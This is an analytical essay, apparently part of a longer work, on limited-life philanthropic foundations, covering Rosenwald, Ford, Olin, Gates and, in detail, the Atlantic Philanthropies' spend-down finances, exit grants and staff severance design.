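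The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in "Corporation and Church Property" (1833), reprinted in *Essays on Economics and Society*, that a founder's wishes should be binding for the founder's lifetime and then for as long as "the foresight of a prudent man may be presumed to reach". He thought this should be a moderate number of years but didn't specify one. English law already limited how long a landowner could tie up an estate for his descendants. Mill found it absurd that the law didn't trust a man to know what would suit his own family in thirty years, yet let him decide how to educate other people's children in five hundred.

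Turgot and Mill both wanted the state to be free to redirect old endowments, and Turgot was also willing to let it suppress them, but neither asked founders to set a closing date. Mill defended endowments for education because he doubted that parents would demand good enough schools. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post about modern critics of philanthropy who cite Mill, points out that attacks on perpetual endowments were an old anti-Catholic theme by Mill's day. That is a reason to be wary of Turgot's picture of church charities, but the argument about changing needs doesn't depend on that picture.

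### Rosenwald's 25-year limit

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, set a time limit on his own foundation, as his grandson Peter Ascoli recounts in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*. On 30 April 1928 Rosenwald told the trustees of the Julius Rosenwald Fund, best known for helping to build schools for Black children in the South, that they must spend everything within 25 years of his death. With about $20 million, the fund was one of the ten largest foundations in the country. No trustee except Rosenwald and Edwin Embree, who ran the fund, could serve more than six years in a row.

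Rosenwald noticed that trustees of large funds liked to preserve the capital and even add to it. He thought organizations that continue indefinitely almost always become bureaucratic and treat their work as a formality. He also believed later generations could "provide for their own needs as they arise."

In two magazine articles in 1929, Rosenwald gave examples of funds whose purpose had become obsolete. One donor had left money to help travellers stranded in St Louis on their way west by covered wagon. After the railway came, thousands of dollars sat in a vault because nobody could lawfully spend them on anything else. Rosenwald did accept endowments for colleges and other institutions that need steady support, as long as the trustees could spend some of the capital. He told the Jewish Daily Bulletin that allowing this would prevent control by the "dead hand".

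Rosenwald thought tight restrictions insulted trustees, so it is odd that a later article, the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*, presents him as a champion of donors' wishes. Under the six-year terms he set for trustees, almost the whole board could have been replaced four times before the foundation's deadline. He wouldn't have allowed so many newcomers if his main fear had been that strangers would change his plans.

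Most of the letters Rosenwald received about the articles were admiring, but A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, was less sure that future generations would be as generous. Another correspondent warned that the argument would do little to persuade donors who wanted a monument to themselves. Ascoli, Rosenwald's grandson, concludes that the campaign had little lasting effect. In 1969 two members of Congress proposed limiting all new foundations to 25 years after the donor's death, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

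Rosenwald died in January 1932, and his fund closed in 1948, about nine years before its deadline, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation. Its assets had all been in Sears shares, which fell from $190 before the October 1929 crash to $10 in June 1932, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. A foundation close to its deadline couldn't have waited for the price to recover.

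### How a foundation drifts

Mission drift, the gradual departure from an organization's founding purposes, can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a mill owner leaves $100 million to support libraries in small industrial towns and names nine friends as trustees. After she dies, they can no longer ask her what she meant. As they retire, the board replaces them with able people who never met her.

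The staff change too. New programme officers come from universities and other foundations, and may hope to return there, so they bring their profession's ideas about what makes a good grant. They also draft the options that the trustees vote on. A founder's interest in libraries can become a programme on "access to knowledge", and then one on education policy. If each complete change of trustees preserves 90% of the founder's priorities, 59% are left after five changes.

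Little outside a foundation stops it from drifting away from its donor's aims. A company that stops giving customers what they want loses sales, and a politician can lose an election. A foundation's grantees have little reason to complain, because they want the next grant. In the United States, a state attorney general can take a charity to court for misusing its assets, but if the charter says only that the money is for the public welfare, few uses would count as misuse.

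The Ford Foundation is the standard example for donors who fear that a lasting foundation will drift from their values. Henry Ford and his son Edsel created it in 1936, and shares in the family's car company later made it very rich. In December 1976 Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned from its board after more than thirty years. His letter called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was hard to see any recognition of this in its work. Some of the donors and trustees whom Ostrower (2009) interviewed for *Limited Life Foundations* said that the elder Ford "must be turning over in his grave."

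Henry Ford and his son Edsel left the Ford Foundation a broad charter and few instructions. Henry Ford II led the foundation around 1950, when it adopted the ambitious national programme that set its later direction. The work he disliked therefore grew partly out of decisions the family had approved.

John M. Olin, an American chemicals and munitions manufacturer, is usually contrasted with Rosenwald. He wanted his foundation to promote free enterprise and to spend its assets within about a generation of his death. James Piereson, who ran the foundation, wrote that Rosenwald had greatly influenced Olin. Olin died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005, still supporting the conservative causes he had favoured.

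Olin had definite political aims and chose trustees who shared them, so the Olin Foundation might have been just as faithful to those aims for the 23 years after his death without an end date. The contrast with the Ford Foundation therefore doesn't show that the end date kept Olin's foundation on course. Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board 29 years after his grandfather died, by which time a foundation on Olin's schedule would have closed. The end date ensured only that the Olin Foundation would close before later trustees could change its direction.

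### The case for keeping a foundation open

One argument for a perpetual foundation is that it eventually gives more in total. A foundation with $100 million that earns 5% a year after inflation can give $5 million a year forever. If it plans to close after 25 years, it can give about $7.1 million a year. The perpetual foundation's total giving passes that of the 25-year foundation in the 36th year and keeps growing.

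Waiting to give is better only if the money grows faster than the cost of doing the same amount of good. Suppose $1,000 would treat 100 people for a disease today. Invested for 25 years at the same rate, it would grow to about $3,400. If treatment still costs $10 a person, it would then treat about 340 people. If the cost has risen to $50, it would treat only 68, and the original 100 would have gone without treatment in the meantime. Rosenwald was in effect betting that costs would rise at least as fast as his money grew, or that later donors would pay for later needs anyway.

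Lowell's doubt about those later donors is still a good objection. A new disease may appear when governments are short of money, and a foundation that has spent twenty years learning who does reliable work in a field can respond faster than a new one. In places with few other funders, losing a foundation can be serious even without a crisis. One foundation head told Ostrower that some of the small charities his foundation supported might have to close along with it. Another interviewee, who was closing his own foundation, still opposed banning perpetual ones because some donors might then give nothing.

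Drift can also correct a founder's mistakes. The Philadelphia merchant Stephen Girard, who died in 1831, left his fortune to a school for poor white orphan boys. The school admitted its first Black pupils in 1968, after years of litigation, and hardly anyone today would say it should have kept to his terms. The St Louis fund for wagon travellers would have done more good if its trustees had been free to change its purpose.

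Two common complaints about perpetual foundations are that they outlive their usefulness and that their trustees drift from the founder's instructions. These problems have opposite causes. A foundation can become useless if its trustees follow the founder's instructions rigidly as needs change, while drift occurs when trustees adapt too readily. A donor can reasonably worry about either, since nobody knows in advance which kind of trustees a foundation will get, but examples of one problem aren't evidence of the other.

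### What the surveys found

Ostrower used a 2003 survey of about 850 US foundations with paid staff, 70 of which (8%) planned a limited life. She later interviewed people at 29 foundations that had planned to close or had been undecided. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a limited-life foundation, paid for the study, but the results aren't especially favorable to limited-life foundations.

In most respects the limited-life foundations were like the others. They had about as many staff, pursued similar goals and were no more or less likely to make long-term grants. One interviewee who had worked with two of them said nobody could have picked them out by their grantmaking. More than a third of interviewees at such foundations said the end date had no influence on them, and more than half had done no planning for it. Most of those who noticed an effect said they gave more money. One put the increase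 at a third, which is close to what the arithmetic above would give for a foundation with just under thirty years to run.

The survey also has the best available evidence on drift from the donor's wishes. Among foundations whose founding donor had died, 91% of limited-life foundations said following the donor's wishes was very important to being effective, compared with 65% of perpetual ones. In the same group, 58% of limited-life foundations and 37% of perpetual ones called the donor's interests a very important criterion in recent grants. Where the donor was still alive, the two types of foundation didn't differ significantly on the importance of the donor's wishes. These results are consistent with perpetual foundations drifting after the founder's death.

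The gap would also appear if the donors who care most about their wishes are the ones who choose an end date and pick loyal trustees. It remained after Ostrower adjusted for a foundation's size and age, but a foundation's age isn't the same as the time since its donor died. About half of the 70 limited-life foundations still had a living donor, so the 91% comes from only about 35 foundations. The survey also recorded what people said about the donor's wishes, whereas measuring drift would require comparing a foundation's grants before and after the donor's death with what the donor had asked for.

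That might often be impossible, because many founders asked for very little. Several of Ostrower's interviewees were trying to guess the wishes of donors who had left no guidelines. Her clearest account of drift came from a trustee who proposed closing a foundation before it strayed from the donor's intent. Colleagues who had never known the donor voted him down, and he suspected they enjoyed the prestige of being on the board. His account fits the theory, but it comes only from the person who lost the vote.

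Ostrower's interviewees most often gave fear of drift as their reason for choosing an end date, and few connected the end date to a strategy for doing more good. When the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations' performance, interviewed leaders of 11 foundations that were spending down, almost all of them cited greater impact as a reason. The choice of foundations may explain some of the difference, since Ostrower deliberately included little-known ones. Leaders may also adopt this reason after the decision, since some of Ostrower's interviewees had come to believe that a deadline made them more effective, although this had played no part in the original choice.

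Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2020) surveyed 150 philanthropic organizations in the Americas, Europe and Asia with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The organizations reported the advantages and disadvantages they saw in different lifespans, so this survey, too, is better evidence of why people choose an end date than of its effects.

### Whether end dates are becoming more common

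Limited-life foundations are often said to be growing more common. According to one estimate in the Johnson Center's *Foundation Exits*, about 19% of family foundations created between 2010 and 2014 plan to spend all their money, compared with 3% of those created before 1970.

But this comparison omits foundations that have already closed, the same flaw as in Kaufman's count of government agencies. Suppose 19 of every 100 foundations created in 1960 had planned to close within forty years, and did. A survey in 2015 could find only the other 81, and its readers might conclude that hardly anyone in 1960 had wanted an end date. Surveys taken at different times are a better guide, and they show no rise up to 2003. Ostrower cites one from the early 1980s in which 10% of foundations planned to close, slightly more than the 8% in her own data. The share may have risen since then.

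In the 2010s, only one in six foundation chief executives saw substantial promise in spending down as a way to increase foundations' impact, according to two studies cited in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *A Date Certain* (2017). In the later study, 19% said they weren't sure, more than for any other practice listed. InvestmentNews' *Small family foundations grapple with losses, costs* reports a study which found that many family foundations didn't state an intended lifespan in their documents, and that most of those planning to spend down hadn't started.

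The Gates Foundation, the largest in the US, had planned to close 20 years after the deaths of Bill Gates, Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead close on 31 December 2045, after spending about $200 billion over two decades. If Gates lives to 90, the foundation would have stayed open until at least 2065 under the old plan.

The Gates Foundation's old plan limited how long it could run without its founders, as Rosenwald's did. Under the new plan, Gates could still be alive when the foundation closes, two months after his 90th birthday. The argument that money does more good when spent soon therefore explains the new date better than fear of what later trustees might do. The change also gave staff and grantees a fixed date to plan around, because the old deadline depended on an event nobody could schedule. But a living founder who can move the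 closing date up can probably also postpone it.

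## How a foundation spends its last money: the Atlantic Philanthropies and others

Charles Feeney, the American co-founder of the retailer Duty Free Shoppers, also wanted his money spent within his lifetime, but his foundation took twenty years to set a date. In March 1982 he put $5 million into a new foundation in Bermuda, which became the Atlantic Philanthropies. Two and a half years later he gave it almost everything he owned, mostly shares in the company, then worth between $500 million and $1 billion. By the time Atlantic sold the shares, about a dozen years later, its endowment was worth at least $3.5 billion.

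Tony Proscio, a researcher at Duke University, documented Atlantic's closing years in seven reports. The first, *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010), describes how the foundation was spending itself down before anyone had decided that it should. In 1999 Feeney proposed to the board that it give $450 million a year and last another 20 to 30 years. The trustees liked the idea but took no vote. When John Healy became chief executive in late 2001, he told them that, based on the figures, the foundation was on its way to closing, and that staff and grantees deserved to know whether this was the plan. At a retreat in January 2002 the trustees agreed to keep the foundation open for 15 to 18 more years, with grants continuing until about 2016. By Healy's account, they still passed no formal resolution.

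Atlantic completed its last grant commitments in December 2016, as its final chief executive, Christopher Oechsli, wrote in *Finished, But Not Done* (2016). Feeney signed the dissolution papers in September 2020. By then Atlantic had made more than 6,500 grants worth over $8 billion, according to Oechsli's closing letter, *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off*. Atlantic kept to its schedule for closing, but many of its staff came to think it had started planning too late.

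### The arithmetic of running out

To reach zero on a chosen date, a foundation has to work out how much it can pay each year. Suppose it has assets A, earns a return r and makes n equal payments of P, one at the end of each year. The payments, discounted to today, must add up to what it has:

A = P/(1 + r) + P/(1 + r)² + … + P/(1 + r)ⁿ

Summing the series and solving for P gives

P = A·r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

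A foundation that starts with $1 billion and earns 5% a year can pay out about $80 million a year for 20 years, or 8% of its starting assets. Over ten years it can pay out about $130 million a year. As the number of years (n) grows, the annual payment falls towards the amount the foundation could pay forever, which is its starting assets times its rate of return (A·r), here $50 million.

US rules require private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The Associated Press reports in *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually* that many treat this minimum as a ceiling, and that some philanthropists have lobbied to raise it by about a percentage point. The Wallace Global Fund (2026) announced in September that it would spend its entire endowment.

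A higher minimum payout wouldn't by itself close a foundation, because the minimum is a share of whatever is left. A foundation that earned 5% and paid out 8% of its current assets every year would still have about half its money after 20 years. To spend everything, it has to keep paying out the same dollar amount as its assets shrink. In the $80 million example, the payment is 8% of assets in the first year but 23% when five years remain.

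Atlantic first planned to give about $400 million a year. Its history, *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020), puts the 2002 endowment at nearly $4 billion in one chapter and $3 billion in another. At the 5.6% return the trustees assumed, $4 billion would support about $400 million a year for 15 years, but $3 billion would support only about $300 million. Share prices were falling, which may explain the two figures, and the trustees soon cut the target to $350 million. Feeney's $450 million a year would have emptied even a $4 billion endowment in less than 13 years.

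### The price of safety

A perpetual foundation often keeps 60% or more of its money in riskier, long-term investments. It pays out only about 5% a year, so after a bad year it can trim its grants and wait for prices to recover. In 2002 Atlantic still invested this way, with a large share of its portfolio in equities.

The safest choice for a foundation with an end date would be index-linked bonds that mature as its grants fall due. Proscio gives their yield as about 2% a year after inflation, whereas Atlantic expected close to 6% from its portfolio. This gap matters less as the end date approaches. With 15 years to go, a foundation with $1 billion can pay $103 million a year at 6% but only $78 million at 2%, about a quarter less. With three years to go, the lower return reduces the annual payment by only about 7%. It therefore makes sense to move into safe assets gradually and finish near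 the end.

Atlantic put much of its money with hedge funds that aimed for a steady return in any market, and it held private equity only while there was time to sell it. In late 2006 it decided to sell its remaining shares, bonds and commodities, worth almost $750 million, although markets were still rising and some observers thought it was too early. During the financial crisis its portfolio fell 16% from peak to trough, while many similar institutions lost twice as much.

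### What a market fall does to the plan

In 2005, Atlantic's managers tested how long steady grantmaking could continue if markets did badly. They assumed a normal return of 6.5% a year after inflation. In their "lackluster" case, the portfolio earned nothing until the end of 2006 and then earned the normal return. In their "bad" case, it earned nothing in the first year and lost 10% in the second.

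| Returns | Grants on budget | Grants $20 million a year over budget for four years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | To the end of 2016 | To the end of 2016 |
| Lackluster | To the end of 2016 | One year less |
| Bad | One year less | Two years less |

Atlantic exceeded the budget its trustees had endorsed. In 2006 and 2007, investment returns of more than 14% a year covered the excess. In 2008, Atlantic exceeded the budget by more than $100 million just as markets collapsed.

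The crisis also exposed a weakness in Atlantic's budgeting. Atlantic had set a budget for the grants it promised each year but not for the cash it paid out, which could be spread over five years for a single grant. By June 2009 it owed grantees about $850 million from earlier promises. Its investment staff warned that if it kept selling the assets that were easiest to sell, it might not be able to sell the rest in time. Atlantic cut the year's grant budget by $20 million and, for the first time, capped its annual payments, at just under $550 million in 2009, falling to $400 million by 2012.

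A market fall does more damage late in the plan because the foundation has already promised more of its money. At the end of 2012 Atlantic had about $1.4 billion and had committed $764 million of it, according to The NonProfit Times' *The Long Goodbye*. That left $636 million for new grants. A fall of 16%, like the one in the crisis, would have cut that sum by about a third, to $412 million. A fall twice as large would have cut it by 70%. Atlantic had only four years of grantmaking left, so it would have had little chance of recovering the loss unless it moved its end date.

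Atlantic began turning its investments into cash in 2015 and finished by the end of 2016, though its leaders knew they might give up tens of millions of dollars in earnings. During those two years they valued non-cash assets at 5% to 25% below their listed value. They then subtracted everything the foundation owed or might owe, including a reserve for lawsuits, and gave away only what remained.

Harvey Dale, Atlantic's first chief executive, had suggested another approach in 2007. He argued that the foundation could keep some riskier assets for their higher returns and give another charity any that remained unsold at the end. One trustee called this "shadow perpetuity", because the money would outlive the foundation. Others pointed out that few grantees could manage such assets, though Cornell University might be able to.

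Atlantic eventually did a small version of this with Cornell. It still owed the university $120 million of a $350 million grant for a new campus in New York, and it paid with its remaining private equity, worth almost $160 million. Cornell repaid the difference over the following year as the investments produced cash. The deal was more modest than what Dale had in mind, because its purpose was to settle a debt and get out of private equity, but it shows that a foundation doesn't have to sell everything before it closes.

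### Working back from the end

A closing date should also determine which grants a foundation makes. Suppose a foundation that will close in 2035 wants a new law passed and wants to support the first two years of carrying it out. The law has to pass by 2033. If the campaign is likely to take five years, it has to start by 2028, and the foundation must choose its grantees before then.

For years Atlantic didn't plan like this. In 2003 it adopted a mission statement that, in Proscio's judgement, would have suited any well-run perpetual foundation. Some trustees saw no problem with that, since 15 years was longer than many perpetual foundations stay in one field. Their view was reasonable in 2003 but became less so as the remaining time shrank. In June 2008 Gara LaMarche, Healy's successor, told the board that Atlantic had a plan for its money and its key staff but none for leaving the fields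 and countries where it worked. He urged the trustees to "imagine the end of Atlantic and work back from there."

They took three more years to agree on principles for the final grants. *2020 Hindsights* (2018), a list of lessons from Atlantic Philanthropies' staff and board, acknowledges that grantmaking continued into 2011 much as before, sometimes as if the foundation were perpetual. It attributes this partly to changes of leadership, and also describes a conflict between Feeney, who liked to seize opportunities as they arose, and a board that wanted structured decisions. The dispute peaked in 2011, when the chief executive and some board members left.

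By then Atlantic was starting to make decisions "that can't be un-made", as Proscio put it in *Feeling the Pressures of a Limited Life*. Unlike a perpetual foundation, it was running out of time to reopen any programme it closed too early. Its staff later judged that it had left some fields too abruptly, including higher education in the United States and Viet Nam. They also thought it had put too little money into implementing the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law that its grantees had helped to pass.

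The staff's advice in *2020 Hindsights* for avoiding such mistakes is to set goals early and try to stick to the plan, but also to adjust course quickly when circumstances change, because Atlantic had sometimes stuck to its plan for too long. Both lessons are sensible, but they don't help a foundation recognize which mistake it is making at the time.

### From a gradual decline to a final burst

Atlantic originally planned to build up its programmes for two or three years, keep grants roughly steady for ten, and then wind them down while grantees found other funders. Oechsli, who took over in 2011, thought this wasted the ending. The board added a fourth stage of large final grants without changing the end date. *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014) describes this as a shift from a diminuendo to a crescendo. Atlantic ended its regular programmes earlier than planned,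 which freed money for the new grants.

The largest final grants paid for the Atlantic Fellows, seven fellowship programmes for people working on problems such as dementia and racial inequality. Atlantic committed $660 million to them in 2015 and 2016, about a twelfth of everything it ever gave. Oechsli's closing letter gives the total as more than $740 million.

After thirty years a foundation knows more than it ever has about who does reliable work, and it no longer needs to save anything for later, which is a good argument for a final burst of spending. But it also has the least time to correct a mistake. Atlantic's staff concluded that their best large grants had followed a series of small ones that tested the idea, and a foundation with two years left can't do much testing. Proscio wrote in his sixth report that Atlantic's large new projects were "still in their infancy" at the end of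 2016. Atlantic did stagger the launch of the fellowships so that it could learn from the first ones.

Two smaller projects show what can go wrong and how to reduce the risk. The first was meant to prepare school students in Northern California for jobs in health care. It required several organizations to work together for the first time, but Atlantic made the grants only a few months before the responsible programme officer was due to leave. Two of the grantees then changed leaders. Because Atlantic was closing soon, it chose to pay most of the money for these five-year grants within 18 months, which presumably left it with little leverage if the work went badly. Atlantic had hired another foundation to monitor the project, but Atlantic's few remaining staff still had to step in.

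The second project, which raised capital for health care in poor communities, was also risky, and Atlantic had put it together comparatively quickly. This time the departing officer arranged for the consultants who had helped design the project to work closely with the grantee from the start. According to Lurie, the project met all its targets, and other investors eventually put in three times as much as Atlantic had. Two cases can't prove that the consultants were the reason it succeeded, but a funder that is about to leave needs somebody who knows the project and will stay.

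### Exit grants and dependent charities

An exit grant is a final grant meant to help an organization manage without the funder. The most generous kind would be an endowment, but a charity that receives $1 million a year would need a $20 million endowment earning 5% to replace that income forever. Atlantic decided against endowments because of this cost.

What a grant pays for also affects how hard it is for the grantee when the money ends. A nonprofit that uses a grant for a new building or computer system doesn't usually need the same money again the next year, but one that hires staff does. "Growing a nonprofit organization is a lot easier than shrinking one," David Sternlieb, Atlantic's chief operating officer, told Lurie.

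At first Atlantic required grantees to match their final grants with money from elsewhere. Strong fundraisers managed this easily, but many smaller groups brought in only one-time donations. Matching can also leave a charity worse off later. Suppose a second foundation matches a charity's final grant of $1.5 million over the same three years. In the fourth year both grants are gone, and if the second foundation prefers to move on after a few years, the charity has used up its best prospect for new funding. Atlantic eventually relaxed the rule for some grantees and waived it for a few. Bringing in other funders at the start of a programme worked better. For example, when Atlantic gradually withdrew from the campaign against the US death penalty, the group of foundations that had jointly funded it stayed together.

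The hardest exits were in small places where Atlantic had given a great deal. Its grants in Northern Ireland totaled $570 million, or about $300 for each of the region's 1.9 million people, compared with about $12 a person in the United States. Some grantees outside the United States had relied on Atlantic for most of their funding. In the Republic of Ireland, Atlantic encouraged small groups with similar missions to merge, but few would do more than work together.

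Some grantees kept expecting more money even after Atlantic had told them it was leaving. The final burst of grants made this worse, and a gradual decline would have been easier to understand. Some grantees whose funding had ended assumed they could apply for the new grants.

Atlantic eventually decided that preserving what its grantees had achieved mattered more than keeping every grantee operating. For example, its grantees had helped win a 2007 law in Viet Nam that requires motorcyclists to wear helmets, and the law doesn't depend on foundation money. But many policy gains are less secure. The last of Proscio's *Harvest Time* reports includes two policy projects that faced changing political conditions after the final grants, one on dementia care in Ireland and one on civic participation in the United States.

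Most of this evidence comes from people whom Atlantic employed or paid. Atlantic commissioned Proscio's reports, though he interviewed grantees as well as staff and trustees, promised them anonymity and drew his own conclusions. Atlantic interviewed no grantees for *2020 Hindsights*, which says that some grantees were left "scrambling" for money and that some hadn't taken full responsibility for finding it. The grantees might well have described the same events differently. Nonprofit Quarterly noted that Atlantic had kept its endowment offshore to avoid reporting requirements, which limits what outsiders can check.

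The admissions of failure are still fairly credible, because a foundation has little reason to invent them. Its claims of lasting success need more support. The best test would be to check every recipient of a final grant five or ten years later, to see which organizations had survived and what they were still doing.

### Newer closures

Oechsli thought Atlantic's "runway was just a little too short". The Dorot Foundation, a Jewish family foundation with $158 million, has tried to avoid this problem. It announced that it would close in 2034 before working out how, to give grantees eight years to prepare, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Dorot Foundation to spend down its endowment, sunset in 2034*. At a 5% return, it could spend about $24 million a year until then, roughly three times the legal minimum. The early notice helps grantees only if Dorot soon tells them how much of that money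 they can expect.

The Gates Foundation has more time than Atlantic had in 2002, and far more money. It plans to spend $200 billion, an average of $10 billion a year, and its 2026 budget is $9 billion, according to The Independent's *Gates Foundation unveils $9 billion budget and plans to cut staff*. So far its spending looks like Atlantic's in the steady stage, when closing was far enough away to ignore.

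The Evelyn and Walter Haas Jr. Fund, which paid for the groundwork of Freedom to Marry, will make a few large final grants before closing in 2028 and divide its remaining assets among three branches of the family, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *San Francisco's Haas Fund to shutter in 2028, distribute assets to offspring*. The family's next generation will then choose its own causes. Because the fund doesn't have to spend everything by its closing date, it avoids much of the financial problem that Atlantic faced. Its grantees will have about two years to replace its support, and the money they lose may go to unrelated causes.

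## Keeping and paying staff until an organization closes

A foundation that is spending its last money still needs people to monitor grants, sell investments and finish the accounts. Those people know their jobs are ending, so they may take a good offer elsewhere before the work is done. If they stay, they have a reason to prolong the work, and a payment that keeps them from leaving early can strengthen that reason.

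### What it costs to keep someone

Suppose the chemist at the invented charity that tests wells for arsenic earns $100,000 a year. In 2029, the year before the charity closes, a laboratory offers her a permanent job at the same salary. If she turns it down, she expects to be out of work for four months after the closure. Four months' pay is about $33,000, so to keep her, the charity has to offer at least that much as a stay bonus, which an employee receives only by remaining until an agreed date.

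The chemist may also worry that the charity will run out of money before it pays her. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of receiving the bonus, it has to be about $41,700 ($33,333 divided by 0.8) to be worth as much on average, and more if she dislikes risk.

An uncertain closing date raises the bonus needed to keep an employee. With a firm date, she can start applying for jobs a few months ahead and tell employers when she will be free. If that cuts her expected time out of work to two months, a bonus of about $16,700 is enough. If the board says only that the charity will close sometime in 2030, she can't promise employers a starting date, so she might expect six months without work and want $50,000.

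The effect of an extension depends on when the bonus is due. Suppose the board keeps the charity open for six months beyond 1 March 2030. If the bonus is due when the charity actually closes, the chemist still has a reason to stay, although she has to wait longer for her money. If it is due on 1 March, she can collect it and leave the next day. If she has another equal offer by then, the charity must find a second $33,000 to keep her. Paying half on the planned date and half at closure would split the risk between her and the charity.

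The charity has to budget for all this early. If its five employees together earn $400,000 a year, four months' pay for all of them comes to about $133,000, more than a quarter of the $500,000 left for closing.

### Paying people without rewarding delay

If the charity closes only when the chemist has tested the last well, she earns another $8,300 in salary for each month of delay. A bonus due at closure doesn't discourage delay, because she receives it however late the charity closes.

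A bonus paid on a fixed date removes what staff would gain by delaying, as long as nobody extends the date. But an employee responsible for testing wells would receive it even if half of them were still untested.

The charity could instead pay her for finishing the tests. To cancel the gain from delay, the bonus would have to shrink by at least a month's salary for every month she is late, so a $33,000 bonus would be gone after four months. The charity could also guarantee her salary until the planned closing date even if she finishes early. Either way she has a reason to rush, so somebody has to check her results. An agency selling office blocks has a similar problem, since its staff can meet almost any sales target by cutting prices. People paid for results can also lose money because of delays they didn't cause, such as the months NAMA spent waiting for parliament to dissolve it.

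| Term | Effect on leaving early | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus due at actual closure | Strong reason to stay | Rewards delay, because salary continues and the bonus is safe |
| Bonus due on a fixed date | Strong reason to stay until that date, none afterwards | No reward unless staff can get the date extended |
| Bonus due on finishing a task | Reason to stay until the task is done | Discourages delay if the bonus shrinks fast enough, but may encourage careless work |
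| Severance that grows with service | Reason to stay if early leavers lose some of it | Can reward delay, especially just before an increase |
| Long notice | Gives staff time to plan, and also time to leave | Little effect if the date is firm |
| Retraining and help finding work | Shortens the time out of work, but makes leaving easier | Weakens the reason to delay |

Freedom to Marry promised its employees at least three months' pay after the Supreme Court's decision. This avoided the problem of delay because the employees could not postpone the ruling.

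### Atlantic's severance plan

When Atlantic's trustees decided in 2002 to close the foundation, Healy, then its chief executive, expected the news to damage staff loyalty. He later told Proscio that he had been wrong. The closure was about 15 years away, and employees were more worried about what would happen to their programmes.

Atlantic's leaders disagreed about whether they needed to keep existing staff. One trustee thought the foundation could easily replace good people with better ones. The Beldon Fund, an American environmental foundation that closed in 2009, had recruited talented staff more easily than many outsiders expected. But an Atlantic employee pointed out that a newcomer needs a year or more to learn the job. A foundation can accept that delay with ten years left, but not with two. Outside the United States, few programme staff left voluntarily, probably because there were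 few other foundations to join. These staff would also find it hardest to get similar work after Atlantic closed.

The mood changed when Atlantic began cutting jobs in 2011 and 2012. One employee told Proscio that staff never knew which morning would bring "the tap on the shoulder". The uncertainty also harmed the work of staff who remained. Another employee stopped promising grantees anything more than a couple of months ahead and thought the grantees had noticed.

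Atlantic had kept its severance formula secret, and staff suspected that managers applied it inconsistently. In April 2012 it presented a new severance plan to its staff around the world. Severance rose with every three years of service, and senior managers would get at least 12 months' pay. Employees who left up to three months before their planned date kept their full severance, and those who left earlier still got a percentage. Lurie reports that in a confidential survey two months later, staff overwhelmingly called the plan generous and fair.

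The three-month allowance was a sensible compromise, because a good job offer seldom arrives in the exact week an employee is due to leave. A drawback of the three-year steps, at least in principle, was that someone two months short of the next step had a reason to argue for a later departure date.

Atlantic's managers also debated whether to tell employees their departure dates early, since they might lose interest in their work. The managers decided that clarity was worth the risk. In the summer of 2013, almost every employee received a projected date, usually at least six months away. Some dates were firm, while others were provisional and could move later if work remained. Some employees said they would rather have a fixed date so that they could plan, although managers had assumed that people would welcome extensions. Most employees were relieved to have a date, but some resented colleagues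 who would stay longer. Atlantic also limited departures to June and December, so the remaining staff did not have a farewell party every few weeks.

The foundation had 124 staff in 2010 and the equivalent of about 21 in March 2018. Its managers found it hard to predict staffing needs more than two years ahead. They cut the grants management team too quickly and had to add someone back.

Some programme staff disagreed with their managers about how long their programmes should continue, which was the clearest sign of pressure to delay. Some of them may have been right, since Atlantic later concluded that it had left several fields too abruptly. The person who knows best how much work remains is often the one whose job depends on the estimate, so it is hard to tell good advice from self-interest. Atlantic consulted everyone but left the final decision to its chief executive. Feeney had pressed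 for faster exits because he didn't want the timetable to slip.

In *Retaining an Engaged Staff to the End*, Atlantic's head of human resources, Nielsen, reports that staff stayed until they had completed their work "in almost all instances". But she had led the design of the plan, and she wrote in February 2015, when many employees still had almost two years to go. Atlantic also paid well and gave even junior employees unusual independence, so many might have stayed on ordinary terms. The hardest case would be an employee who had a rare job offer but also had unfinished work that no colleague could take over. Under a strict reading of the rules, she would lose most or all of her severance if she took the job. As of early 2014, Atlantic had not had a serious dispute of this kind.

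### A year's work somewhere else

In 2014 The Atlantic Philanthropies started paying for some departing employees to work at other organizations for up to 12 months. The foundation's *Supporting Atlantic's Staff in its Final Phase* lists 49 of these fellowships, which cost $6.7 million in total, or about $137,000 each. The total was roughly 0.08% of everything the foundation gave away (its own figure of less than 0.01% appears to be a mistake).

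To become a fellow, an employee had to propose a job at a host organization that would advance Atlantic's aims without displacing anyone. Atlantic paid up to the full cost, with a $200,000 limit for senior staff, and could ask a large host to contribute up to 20%. Fellows earned what the host paid comparable employees, often less than they had earned at Atlantic. They also gave up a smaller allowance for training.

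The chemist would need only $33,000 to cover her four months out of work, so a fellowship is an expensive way to keep an employee. But the money also paid for a year of work at an organization in a field Atlantic cared about. The 12 months started when the Atlantic job ended, so employees had nothing to gain by delaying their departure.

A charity might accept a fellow it didn't want in order to please a funder, so Atlantic excluded organizations that were candidates for its grants or expected future funding, and required employees to get their manager's agreement before approaching a host. Only a few fellowships ended early. Some hosts kept their fellows, including the human rights organization that took the first fellow, Atlantic's former receptionist.

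### Staffing the Resolution Trust Corporation

The RTC, which cleaned up after failed thrifts, relied on temporary staff and on a guarantee of further work for its permanent employees. In early 1992 the RTC and the FDIC, which would take over its remaining work, agreed to restrict permanent hiring at both bodies. Helfer (1995), the FDIC's chairman, reported in *The Statutory Transition of the Remaining Operations of the Resolution Trust Corporation* that about three quarters of the RTC's 5,200 employees held time-limited appointments by April 1995. The RTC had employed 8,500 at its peak in 1992 and could shrink largely by letting appointments lapse.

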